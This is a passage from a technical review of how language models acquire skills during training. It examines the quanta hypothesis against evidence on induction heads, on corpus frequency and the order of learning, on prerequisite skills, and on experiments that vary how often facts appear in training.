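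Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000, while function-vector scores began to rise at around step 16,000 and kept rising gradually until the end. Some heads had high induction scores at first, then lost them as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction heads may help the more complex function-vector heads develop, but they did not test whether blocking induction heads during training would prevent function-vector heads from forming.

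If such heads do change function, the parts of a network that implement an early quantum are not permanent. That would be as hard to reconcile with the simple theory as the feature turnover that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia. But the evidence is coarse, because it comes from only eight checkpoints per model. A head's induction score would also fall if the head kept its old function and added others.

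### Two routes for copying

Copying may be more than one skill. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of copying head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, as in the circuit above. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. In copying "windowpane", for example, a token head attends to the word's next token, while a concept head attends to its last token.

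To separate the roles of token heads and concept heads, the researchers disabled one kind at a time while the models completed lists of words. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it could still copy random tokens but was much worse at translation and synonyms. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. With 32 token heads disabled, the model tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a program loop as an equivalent single line. The Llama and OLMo models gave similar results overall, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

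English words that a model can copy by either route are a problem for the distinction between monogenic and polygenic tokens. A model that has already learned one route might gain almost nothing on these tokens from learning the other. The loss curve for such a token could then have one clean drop, making the token look monogenic even though the finished model has two mechanisms for predicting it.

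The two routes may also have a common origin. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token-copying scores earlier in training, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind, symbolic induction heads, which continue patterns of abstract variables and whose outputs resemble function vectors. Induction looks less like a single indivisible skill as its definition broadens to include these other kinds of heads.

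### From a common skill to rare ones

Induction heads show that a language model can acquire a specific, general skill in a short part of training, with a recognisable effect on many individual tokens. But they are poor evidence of how typical this is, because repetition occurs in almost every document and copying tends to come first among the skills in test suites. Copying is so common that Michaud and colleagues filtered many copied tokens out of their gradient clusters.

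Most quanta in the theory help on far fewer tokens than induction heads do. The thousandth helps on about one token in 22,000. Even if learning it cut the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats, the mean loss would fall by only about 0.0002 nats, which is too little to notice. Induction heads became the standard example partly because their effect was large enough to see, so they are a selected case, much like the sharpest drops among the loss curves of 10 million tokens.

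The timing of induction heads is also a weak test of the link between a skill's frequency and when models learn it. Induction heads form in the first few per cent of training, so their timing doesn't show how long models take to learn a skill a thousand times rarer.

The explanation for the sudden drop in loss may apply to other skills, even if induction heads are not typical of them. Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that loss falls abruptly when a skill needs several parts that are of little use separately, and smoothly when only one part is missing. Neither condition depends on how common the skill is. A rare skill that requires a new combination of heads might therefore appear suddenly, while a rare fact that fits into an existing mechanism might improve a little with each exposure. That would favour the weak quanta hypothesis, and the share of skills that are discrete would depend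 on how many need their own new circuits.

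## Corpus frequency compared with the order of learning

The quanta theory predicts when models should learn even those skills that are too rare to leave a bump in the mean loss. If learning time is inversely proportional to use frequency, a skill that helps on a tenth as many tokens takes ten times as many steps to learn. With the weaker dependence that Michaud and colleagues measured on multitask sparse parity, an exponent of 0.81, it takes about 6.5 times as many. If a model learns a skill that helps on one token in 1,000 at step 1,000, it should learn rarer but equally difficult skills at these steps:

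| Use frequency | Time proportional to 1/p | Time proportional to p^(−0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 42,000 |

Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, which is long enough to tell the two rules apart if the use frequencies are known.

The figure of 0.81 probably depends on the training setup. In the parity experiments in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the scaling exponents varied with the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. With the best-performing settings, the exponent for training steps tended to lie between the theory's α/(α+1) and α itself. For α = 0.4, a skill one tenth as common would therefore take between 5 and 10 times as long to learn.

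If the step S at which a model learns a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency p, the model learns every skill after the same number of relevant examples, because that number is proportional to p × S. Under the weaker rule, a skill one tenth as common needs about 35% fewer examples.

### Counting words instead of skills

Researchers can't search a corpus for a skill, so they count words, phrases or names instead. To estimate how often a corpus states that Paris is the capital of France, they might count "Paris", "France" or passages that contain both. *LMEnt* (2025) lists three stand-ins from earlier research on facts: the number of documents, the co-occurrence of terms, and the frequency of n-grams, which are sequences of n words.

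Each stand-in both overcounts and undercounts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact whenever its subject and object appear in the same sentence, even if the sentence doesn't state how they are related. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it would count a sentence about a train from Paris to the south of France but miss "the country's capital is Paris", which doesn't name France. General skills are even harder to count. For example, the number of digits in a corpus is a poor guide to how often a model needs to add.

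Errors in the counts make the relationship look weaker than it is. If a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of the counts is random noise, a true slope of −1 between log learning time and log frequency will appear as −0.75. A shallow slope therefore can't refute the theory, and a poor enough proxy for frequency could hide the relationship completely.

Studies also differ in what they compare the counts with. Some measure when a model learns an item, and others measure how well a finished model performs on it. The theory makes predictions about both, but testing a finished model doesn't show the order in which it learned the items.

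### When models learn words

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) measured when four models learned 611 common English words from a checklist used to study children's vocabulary. Two of the models were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points in training, they averaged each model's loss on each word over up to 512 occurrences. They counted a word as learned when its loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. Chang and colleagues later used the same rule for single tokens.

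In the language models, the logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the logarithm of its learning time, compared with about 1% in children. The first words that all the models learned, such as "the" and "and", were among the most frequent 3%, and the last, such as "giraffe" and "popsicle", were among the least frequent 15%.

This is strong evidence that frequent words are learned first, but it doesn't confirm inverse proportionality. The share of variance explained measures how closely the points follow a line, not the line's slope. It could be just as high if a word one tenth as common took twice as long to learn, instead of the ten times as long that inverse proportionality predicts. A strict power law would also give a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a slightly curved line fitted the two left-to-right models better.

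The definition of "learned" strengthens the link with frequency. In one of the LSTMs, the average loss on "for" was 14.9 bits with random guessing and 4.4 bits at its lowest, so the word counted as learned at about 9.7 bits, halfway between the two. If "for" makes up 1% of the text, a model that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 6.6 bits on it, and would pass the test without knowing anything about when to use the word. Learning overall frequencies doesn't help with rare words in this way. The loss on "lollipop" rose above the level of random guessing while the model was learning those frequencies, and fell only later. Chang and Bergen tried other cutoffs and found that nearly all the predictors still had effects in the same direction, but this doesn't show how much of the 91% to 94% comes from learning overall frequencies.

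Averaging over hundreds of occurrences also hides differences between contexts. In the later study of a million single tokens, Chang and colleagues measured the learning time for each occurrence separately. They then tested how well frequency and other features of the text predicted several properties of the loss curves:

| Property of the loss curve | Explained by token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | Explained by all six features |
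|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 76.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| Final loss | 26.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Total rise in loss during training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |

The 5-gram probability, which is a token's probability given the four tokens before it, was a useful predictor of final loss but almost useless for predicting learning time. Frequency predicted learning time well and final loss rather poorly. Results about what a finished model can predict are therefore weak evidence about when it learned to predict it.

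The result for learning time fits poorly with the quanta hypothesis. A token has the same frequency wherever it occurs, so if frequency explains 76% of the variation, differences between occurrences of the same token can explain at most 24%. But predicting the same token can require very different skills, as with line breaks at the end of a paragraph or of a full line, and under the hypothesis a model should learn these at different times. The halfway point probably mostly reflects the early stage when models learn how common each token is. If so, the study provides little evidence about when they learn later skills.

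### From single words to longer sequences

Language models' predictions at first resemble overall word frequencies and then resemble n-grams of increasing length, as Chang and colleagues found in their own models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for the same pattern in 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models, and 18 new models with three different architectures. For Pythia, they counted n-grams in the Pile, the text the models had trained on.

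They tested the models on more than 110,000 words in sentences that did not appear in the training data. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the log probability the model gave each word from the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. All the models went through the same phases. The influence of overall frequency first rose sharply, then fell as the influence of 5-grams grew, and finally both levelled off. At the peak of the first phase, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Later they explained less, but still at least half, even in the largest models.

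This fits the order the theory predicts, because a longer sequence can never be more common than the shorter ones it contains. For example, "New York City" cannot occur more often than "New York". But longer sequences also take more computation, since the model has to combine information from more positions. The phases would therefore look much the same if models learned simple patterns before complicated ones, regardless of frequency.

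The percentages also have a different meaning from those in the studies of learning time. Here, frequency predicts the probability a model gives a word at one moment, not when the model learns to predict it. The results hardly changed when Michaelov's group used n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not trained on. This is reassuring for researchers who can't search a model's training data, but it means the test is not very sensitive to the frequencies each model saw.

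The timing of the phases does not follow a simple count of examples. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, four times as many as the models trained on OpenWebText. If each phase required a fixed number of examples, the OpenWebText models would need about four times as many steps as Pythia, but they generally needed fewer. The two groups differ in more than batch size, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but the result is consistent with the finding that induction heads form after fewer tokens when batches are smaller.

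### What models know about common and rare facts

Most of the earlier work on frequency tested fully trained models. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models were better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model's factual knowledge increased with the number of relevant documents in its training data.

Biderman and colleagues followed up these results with Pythia, counting terms only in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. For arithmetic, they compared the frequency of the first number in a problem with the average accuracy on all problems that began with it. Frequency was related to accuracy only in the larger models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did poorly even late in training, however common the terms were. Frequency therefore predicts success only if a model can learn the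 task at all. The theory can explain this if arithmetic is too far down the list for a small model to learn, but we can't determine where arithmetic belongs on the list from the frequency of a number.

*LMEnt* and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) test how well models recall facts during training. The second used six checkpoints of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The chance of recalling a fact rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, and the relationship grew stronger as training continued. If all facts were equally difficult, the strict theory would instead predict a step, with the model knowing every fact above some frequency and none below it. A sloping line may mean that models learn facts gradually, but noisy counts or differences in difficulty would also smooth out a step.

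In the *LMEnt* experiments, models both learned and forgot facts throughout training, which the simple theory doesn't allow for. *From Data to Knowledge* questions whether a model learns a fact at any clear point, since related facts can help it make an educated guess. The paper therefore measures recall against the number of times a model has encountered the fact.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found something closer to the fixed number of examples in the theory. They studied relations such as that between a country and its largest city. For some relations, a single linear transformation approximately converts the model's internal vector for a subject into its vector for the answer. To test such a transformation, they used it to edit a subject's vector and checked whether the model changed its answer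 as intended, for example to say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet.

The success of these edits correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with separate counts of the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59). The edits worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in training for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, where the researchers had eight checkpoints, it made no difference whether training reached that number early or late.

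This is what we would expect if the number of examples determines when a model learns something. However, the two OLMo models needed different numbers of examples, while in the simple theory a model's size limits how many quanta it can hold and doesn't affect how many examples each quantum requires. A linear representation is also different from knowledge of a fact. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the average pair had appeared together only about 21 times and the edits succeeded 44% of the time. The thresholds also apply to averages over whole relations. When Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate from the representations how often a particular subject and answer had appeared together, they did little better than guessing the average.

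*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports that corpus statistics predicted the acquisition of facts held out from the fitting. This is a stricter test than fitting a line to facts whose learning times are already known. But the paper also suggests that the amount of evidence isn't all that matters. In an artificial language, models took more than four times as long to begin acquiring otherwise identical facts when the statistical evidence for them was what Picozzi calls "deeper".

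### Counting concepts by name

The studies described so far counted the words a model had to predict or the names in a fact. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on 1,270 criteria for judging texts, which are closer to general skills. Examples include whether a writer uses the active voice and whether a joke has a surprising ending.

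One model labelled texts according to a criterion, and a second model inferred a rule from the labels and wrote it down. The first model then applied that rule to new texts. The researchers measured communication by how well the new labels matched the original criterion. They repeated this with 14 finished models of different abilities and estimated the level of ability at which communication was halfway to its maximum, which they called the onset. The onset is a level of ability across different models, not a point in the training of one model.

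For each criterion, the researchers averaged the log frequencies of the words and adjacent word pairs in its name. They took the counts from Dolma, the open corpus used to train OLMo, because they could not search the models' own training data. They chose the method and the rule for judging the result before looking up any counts.

If models acquire common concepts first, frequency and onset should be negatively correlated. The correlation across all 1,270 criteria was +0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.09. A smaller test used 37 criteria that the more capable models could recognise from the name alone. It required a correlation of −0.35 or lower in both the Llama and Qwen families, and none of the 12 versions of the analysis met that requirement. "Active voice" had a late onset although its words are very common, while "Modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" had an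 early onset for its frequency.

Spangher and colleagues warn that the frequency of a name is a coarse measure of exposure to a concept. The words "active" and "voice" mostly occur in texts about other things, and a novel can contain thousands of active sentences without either word. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against the quanta theory, but it shows how much the success of the earlier studies depends on what they counted. Frequency predicts learning best when researchers count the same word that the model has to produce. The theory is about skills, and the usual counts are least related to frequency of use when the thing being used is a skill.

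### What else differs between common and rare items

Common items also tend to differ from rare ones in other ways. Among Chang and Bergen's 611 words, frequent words were shorter (a correlation of −0.49) and less concrete (−0.64). These differences can't account for their result, since adding word length, concreteness, sentence length and word class to the prediction raised the variance explained by only about one percentage point. When frequency was controlled for, the models learned longer words earlier. Chang and Bergen suggest this is because short words tend to have more meanings.

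Frequency and complexity are harder to separate in grammar. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) describes models that learned in the first 100 training steps which verbs take an object, then learned finer classes of verb, and learned relative clauses only after step 1,000. The order was the same in different training runs. The paper acknowledges that this order could reflect either how common or how abstract the constructions are. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports agreement between different models in the order they learn a wider set of skills, which could also have either explanation.

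In Minniti and colleagues' version of the theory, learning time also depends on difficulty and is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency. A skill that is one tenth as common as another and twice as hard should take 20 times as long to learn. If it is instead half as hard, because the model can reuse something it already knows, it should take five times as long. Without a separate measure of difficulty, almost any relationship between frequency and learning time would fit the theory.

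A model's existing knowledge may also explain part of the apparent effect of frequency on learning new facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports experiments that further trained finished models on documents with updated information. How often a person or place was mentioned best predicted whether a model acquired or retained the new facts. Models briefly learned facts about common names and then lost them, but learned almost nothing about rare ones. The researchers argue that a model needs enough earlier exposure to a name before it can learn something new about it.

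A model can also appear to know more about common things because it prefers common answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. During training, OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters generally first chose the name they had seen more often, then chose by position in the question, and finally chose the correct answer, although some tasks and model sizes skipped a phase. The training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model in the first phase wrongly picks France.

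On many other pairs, choosing the more common name gives the right answer, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency was 0.62). Researchers using a geography test would therefore overestimate the model's knowledge, mostly on pairs in which the right answer is the more common name. Counting mentions more accurately wouldn't solve this. Researchers need either questions whose answers are equally common or training data whose frequencies they have changed.

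## Order of learning across model families, and prerequisite skills

If frequency sets the order of learning, models trained on similar text should learn the same skills in a similar order. Researchers can check this without counting anything in a corpus. But a shared order would also appear if models learned easy skills before hard ones, or if they could not learn some skills until they had others. For example, when a model has to change the form of "run", "RUNNING" is rarer in ordinary text than "running", takes an extra step to produce, and may require the model to know how to form "running" first. All three explanations predict that models learn to produce "RUNNING" later, so finding this order in many models doesn't show which explanation is right.

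### The same 91 tasks in ten models

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu, Kaiser Sun and colleagues compared ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four OLMo, four Pythia and two LLM360 models. They tested each model at about 20 checkpoints within the first trillion tokens of training.

They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital or working out whom "she" refers to. Another 38 composite tasks chained simple ones together. In one, the model had to translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards, giving "olleh". Only exact answers counted. In the main comparison, a task's emergence point was the first checkpoint at which the model got more than 80% right.

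Skills emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' emergence points ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81 over the 45 pairs. Copying emerged early in every model, as expected, because the copying circuit forms early. Changes of case, plurals and verb forms tended to follow, then translation. Multistep arithmetic and many of the composites emerged near the end.

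The two LLM360 models are the most interesting pair for the question of frequency because their training data differed greatly, with one mixture oriented towards code and the other towards ordinary language. Their correlation was 0.87. This might mean that frequency matters less than difficulty, but the listed skills could also have similar relative frequencies in both mixtures. Liu's group did not use corpus frequency as a predictor, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

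Model size seems to matter at least as much as training text. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model agreed more closely with a Pythia model of similar size (0.92) than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.72).

### How much agreement there really is

Part of the agreement comes from tasks that models never learned, which Liu's group treated as tied for last place. Suppose two models learn the same 50 of 100 tasks, but in unrelated orders. The tie among the other 50 is enough to produce a rank correlation of about 0.86. If both models instead fail on only the same 25 tasks, the correlation is still about 0.57. A high correlation can therefore mean that models fail on the same tasks, even if they learn the rest in different orders. This may also explain why the correlation is so high between models of similar size.

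The agreement was much weaker when the researchers defined emergence relative to each model's own best score on a task. They compared several definitions using nine of the models, which make 36 pairs:

| Emergence point | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
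| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models. If a model's best score on three-step sums is 10%, it reaches half of that at 5%, which is a poor indicator of when it learned arithmetic. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold. But a relative threshold also breaks up the group of tasks tied for last in both models, because a model eventually reaches half of its best score on any task it ever gets right. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing those ties. Restricting the correlation to tasks that both models learned would help settle this.

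The study also can't show whether the models learned anything suddenly. Its checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. A skill that took 100 steps to learn and one that took 9,000 could look the same.

### Composites and their parts

If composite skills depend on their parts, models should learn the parts first. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both.

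The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. Suppose a model gets each part right independently, so that its accuracy on the composite is the product of its accuracies on the parts. When it reaches 85% on both parts, it gets only 72% on the composite, below the 80% threshold. The composite could never pass the threshold before its parts, even if the model improved gradually on everything and combining the parts took no additional skill. Composites that a model never learns also count as late. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on most of these stayed near zero throughout training.

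In all three cases where models learned a composite task before both of its parts, the task involved giving the first letter of something. The simple version of this task used a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, so the simple version may have been harder. A model might also learn some composites directly, for example by memorising common capitalised words.

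Liu's group then tried to predict a composite's whole learning curve without testing the model on that composite during training. They represented each task by a vector, usually the average of the model's internal activations just before it gave a correct answer. For each of 26 composites, they combined the learning curves of the other tasks, giving the most weight to tasks with similar vectors. The average R² ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models.

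This is good evidence that models improve at similar times on tasks they represent similarly. But R² here is a squared correlation, which can be high for any two curves that mostly rise. If a model's accuracy jumps from zero to 100% halfway through training and the prediction is a steady climb, R² is still 0.75. R² also doesn't measure how far predicted accuracy is from actual accuracy. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, R² stayed between 0.49 and 0.86, but the average error in accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. Simple tasks therefore help predict when a model improves on a composite task, but are much less useful for predicting how well it does. The method also can't forecast a skill no model has yet, because it needs correct answers to compute the task's vector.

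### Quanta in a dependency graph

The simple quanta theory treats quanta as independent, so a model could learn any of them at any time if it saw enough examples. Minniti and colleagues amend the theory by arranging quanta in a dependency graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the skills that need it. They give the example of computing x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to do it three times. In their version, a model can learn only those quanta whose prerequisites it already has, and it next learns the one with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty.

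Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested the effect of prerequisites with compositional multitask sparse parity. In this task, several of the control bits that select subtasks can be on at once, whereas the original task allows only one. The network must report the parity of all the task bits they select. The main experiment used 64 task bits. Four simple subtasks each used a different 4 of them, and one composite subtask used all 16 of the bits from the simple subtasks.

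When the researchers trained 40 networks on equal amounts of all five subtasks, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples. Most of the 27 needed fewer than 200 million examples in total, and so fewer than 40 million of the composite. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, more than 50 times as many composite examples as most of the 27 had needed.

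The size of the effect reflects how hard parity becomes with more bits. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four values.

However, mixed training may also help in some way other than letting networks reuse the parts. Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the small parities, but 19 of 40 still learned the composite from the mixture, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues also call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong.

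A network can learn skills at different times without storing them in separate neurons. In a related experiment with two unrelated composites, the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one composite recoverable. A little retraining often restored some of the other composite too, and the amount of overlap varied with the random seed.

### When a frequent skill waits for a rare one

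A small example shows how prerequisites can change the order. Suppose skills A, B and C are equally difficult, and that a skill that helps on one token in 1,000 takes 1,000 steps to learn. Learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, but in the last column the model can't start learning B until it has A:

| Skill | Frequency | Step learned if independent | Step learned if B needs A |
|---|---|---|---|
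| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| C | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The most frequent skill is now the last one the model learns. A researcher who knew only the frequencies might conclude that B is 11 times as hard as it is. Doubling the examples of B would save only 500 steps, while doubling the examples of A would save 5,000.

In the example, A can be the rarer skill even though B always relies on it, because A doesn't help on B's tokens until the model also has B. Before then, A lowers the loss only where it is useful by itself, and the frequencies in the table count only those tokens. When some skills depend on others, a skill's use frequency therefore depends on what the model already knows, which makes it even harder to estimate from corpus counts. When Michaud's group trained networks on the composite alone, each of its parts had a use frequency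 of zero, because none lowered the loss by itself.

The prerequisite graph can depend on the training data. Minniti's group trained networks on pairs of parity tasks in which the answer to the "child" task was defined using the answer to its "parent". When child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, the networks learned the parents first. When child examples were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by learning them directly. The functions were the same in both cases, so a list of tasks isn't enough to determine which skills are prerequisites. This is a problem for the idea that all models learn quanta in the same order, though models trained on similar text still could.

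The explanation of the scaling curve can still hold if skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues suppose that basic skills are few and widely used, while skills further along the dependency graph are numerous and specialised. If each level of the graph multiplies the total number of skills by 10 and divides their typical frequency by about 12, the frequencies follow the power law that the Pythia exponent of 0.083 requires. Nobody has measured these numbers for language.

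### The domino effect

Models can also learn skills one after another when neither depends on the other. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task began to improve rapidly only once the network had finished learning the common one, a pattern the researchers call the domino effect. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than ten times as long.

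They explain it as competition for the network's weight updates. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network still has to learn, starting at 1 and falling to zero. In their model,

duᵢ/dt = −η · Bᵢpᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ + N₀)

where pᵢ is the skill's frequency, η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted effort. Bᵢ is 1 for independent skills, and for others it is meant to stay small until the network has the prerequisites. With two independent skills of relative frequency 1 and 0.1 and no waste, the common skill at first gets 91% of the learning and the rare one 9%. Once the network has learned the common skill, the rare one gets all of it.

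This competition depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients for the two skills, so neither slows the other down, and learning time is roughly inversely proportional to frequency. The competition is strongest when the optimizer uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The common skill's gradient then determines nearly every sign until it fades, after which the rare skill's gradient can move the weights just as fast. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, behaves in a way that is between the two.

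Learning one skill before another therefore doesn't establish that the first is a prerequisite for the second. To isolate the effect of dependence, Ziming Liu's group trained a network on three equally frequent tasks, which were the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had finished the other two. The researchers then replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which shares no bits with the other tasks, and the network learned this version much later. Frequency and the number of bits were the same in both runs, so the difference is good evidence that the smaller parities helped. The comparison of language models has no equivalent control.

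With suitable values of Bᵢ, the model can also reproduce the pattern in the table above. In one simulation, the rarest of three skills was a prerequisite for the second rarest, which was a prerequisite for the most common. The skills were learned in that order, from rarest to most common.

### Choosing training data by skill order

Earlier work tested skill order by changing the training data. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, drew an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needed no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of A and B than from B alone. This test is demanding because only half of the mixture is about B.

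Some skills passed this test on real data. A model trained on equal parts of Spanish question writing, English question writing, and question answering in both languages had 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained only on that task, even though it saw only a quarter as many examples of the task. The same dataset shows why frequency and dependence are hard to separate in ordinary text. Spanish makes up 5% of the dataset and question writing 4%, but Spanish question writing makes up only 0.2%, so the skill that probably has the most prerequisites is also by far the rarest.

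An arrow in this graph can connect two skills even when the second doesn't require the first. In three-digit addition, models learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when they also trained on the tens digit, although finding the ones digit requires no information about the tens. The graph also depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. Grouping one set of instructions by type produced 97% of the possible arrows, while grouping legal texts by source produced only 4%. Neither division gives a useful order, because nearly all the instruction types help one another and almost none of the legal sources do.

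Chen and colleagues used such graphs in a method called Skill-It, which repeatedly shifts training towards skills the model has not yet learned and towards their prerequisites. A 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on a set of standard tests after 1 billion tokens of further training with Skill-It than after 3 billion tokens drawn evenly from the available sources. This shows that the order and mixture of data matter, but the "skills" in that experiment were whole data sources, far broader than quanta.

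They also trained a model on logic puzzles that involved five known skills and tried to recover the skills by clustering the examples. Clustering by text embeddings matched at most 39% of examples to the right skill, while clustering by how the loss on each example changed over ten training runs matched 61%. Loss curves thus contained information about which examples shared a skill, but even with only five skills the method got many examples wrong.

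An experiment in *Logic Before Language* (2026) suggests that early training can affect particular skills far more than mean loss. Models that trained on formal logic before ordinary text averaged 87.4% on 17 tasks, compared with 77.3% for models that trained only on text. Their perplexity was just 1% lower, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats per token. Two other kinds of symbolic training lowered perplexity by nearly as much, but those models averaged 80.3% and 76.8%, so the benefit depended on what the models learned first.

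## Experiments that change how often something appears in training

Researchers can separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty by varying how often the same kind of item appears in the training text and keeping everything else the same. For example, they can invent similar facts and randomly choose which appear 20 times and which appear 1,000 times, so the two groups should be equally hard on average. Invented facts are also easy to count because they appear nowhere else in the training text.

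### Thresholds and gradual gains

In the quanta theory, a model learns a quantum once it has seen τ relevant examples. Suppose τ is 1,000 and a model trains on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia did. A fact that appears once per 100 million tokens will have appeared 1,000 times after 100 billion tokens, so the model learns it a third of the way through training. A fact that appears once per billion tokens appears only 300 times, so the model never learns it. In general, a model trained on D tokens learns facts with a frequency p above τ/D, which here is one appearance per 300 million tokens.

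Alternatively, every appearance might help a little. If the loss on a fact starts at 10 bits and each appearance removes 0.01 bits, the rarer fact ends with a loss of 7 bits instead of 10. A test that only counts right answers could miss this difference, because the model would not give the answer a probability of one half until about the 900th appearance.

### Small gains that fade

Hoyeon Chang, Jinho Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of single exposures. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and others only once. After each step, they measured the probability the models assigned to phrases that tested the new facts.

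The probability rose soon after each exposure and then declined until the next one. After the last exposure, the share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results.

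This looks like gradual learning, since the loss did not stay flat until some critical number of exposures. But ten exposures are too few to rule out a later jump after hundreds. The models had also already trained on at least 170 billion tokens, so they probably had the general mechanisms for recalling facts.

Hoyeon Chang and colleagues suggest a different kind of threshold, based on the interval between exposures. If a model forgets everything it gained from one exposure before the next, it will never learn the fact, however long it trains. They estimated this threshold by extrapolating the forgetting curves and warn that the true threshold probably varies between facts. If they are right, this is a problem for the theory's account of data scaling, in which more text always lets a model learn rarer quanta, because training for longer on the same mixture adds exposures without shortening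 the intervals between them.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used far more exposures. They inserted 2,048 invented facts, each up to 1,000 times, into the training text of new models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. In models trained on one language, accuracy on multiple-choice questions started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Accuracy showed no sharp step, but averaging over many facts would hide steps that occurred at different numbers of exposures for different facts.

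### A plateau before the facts

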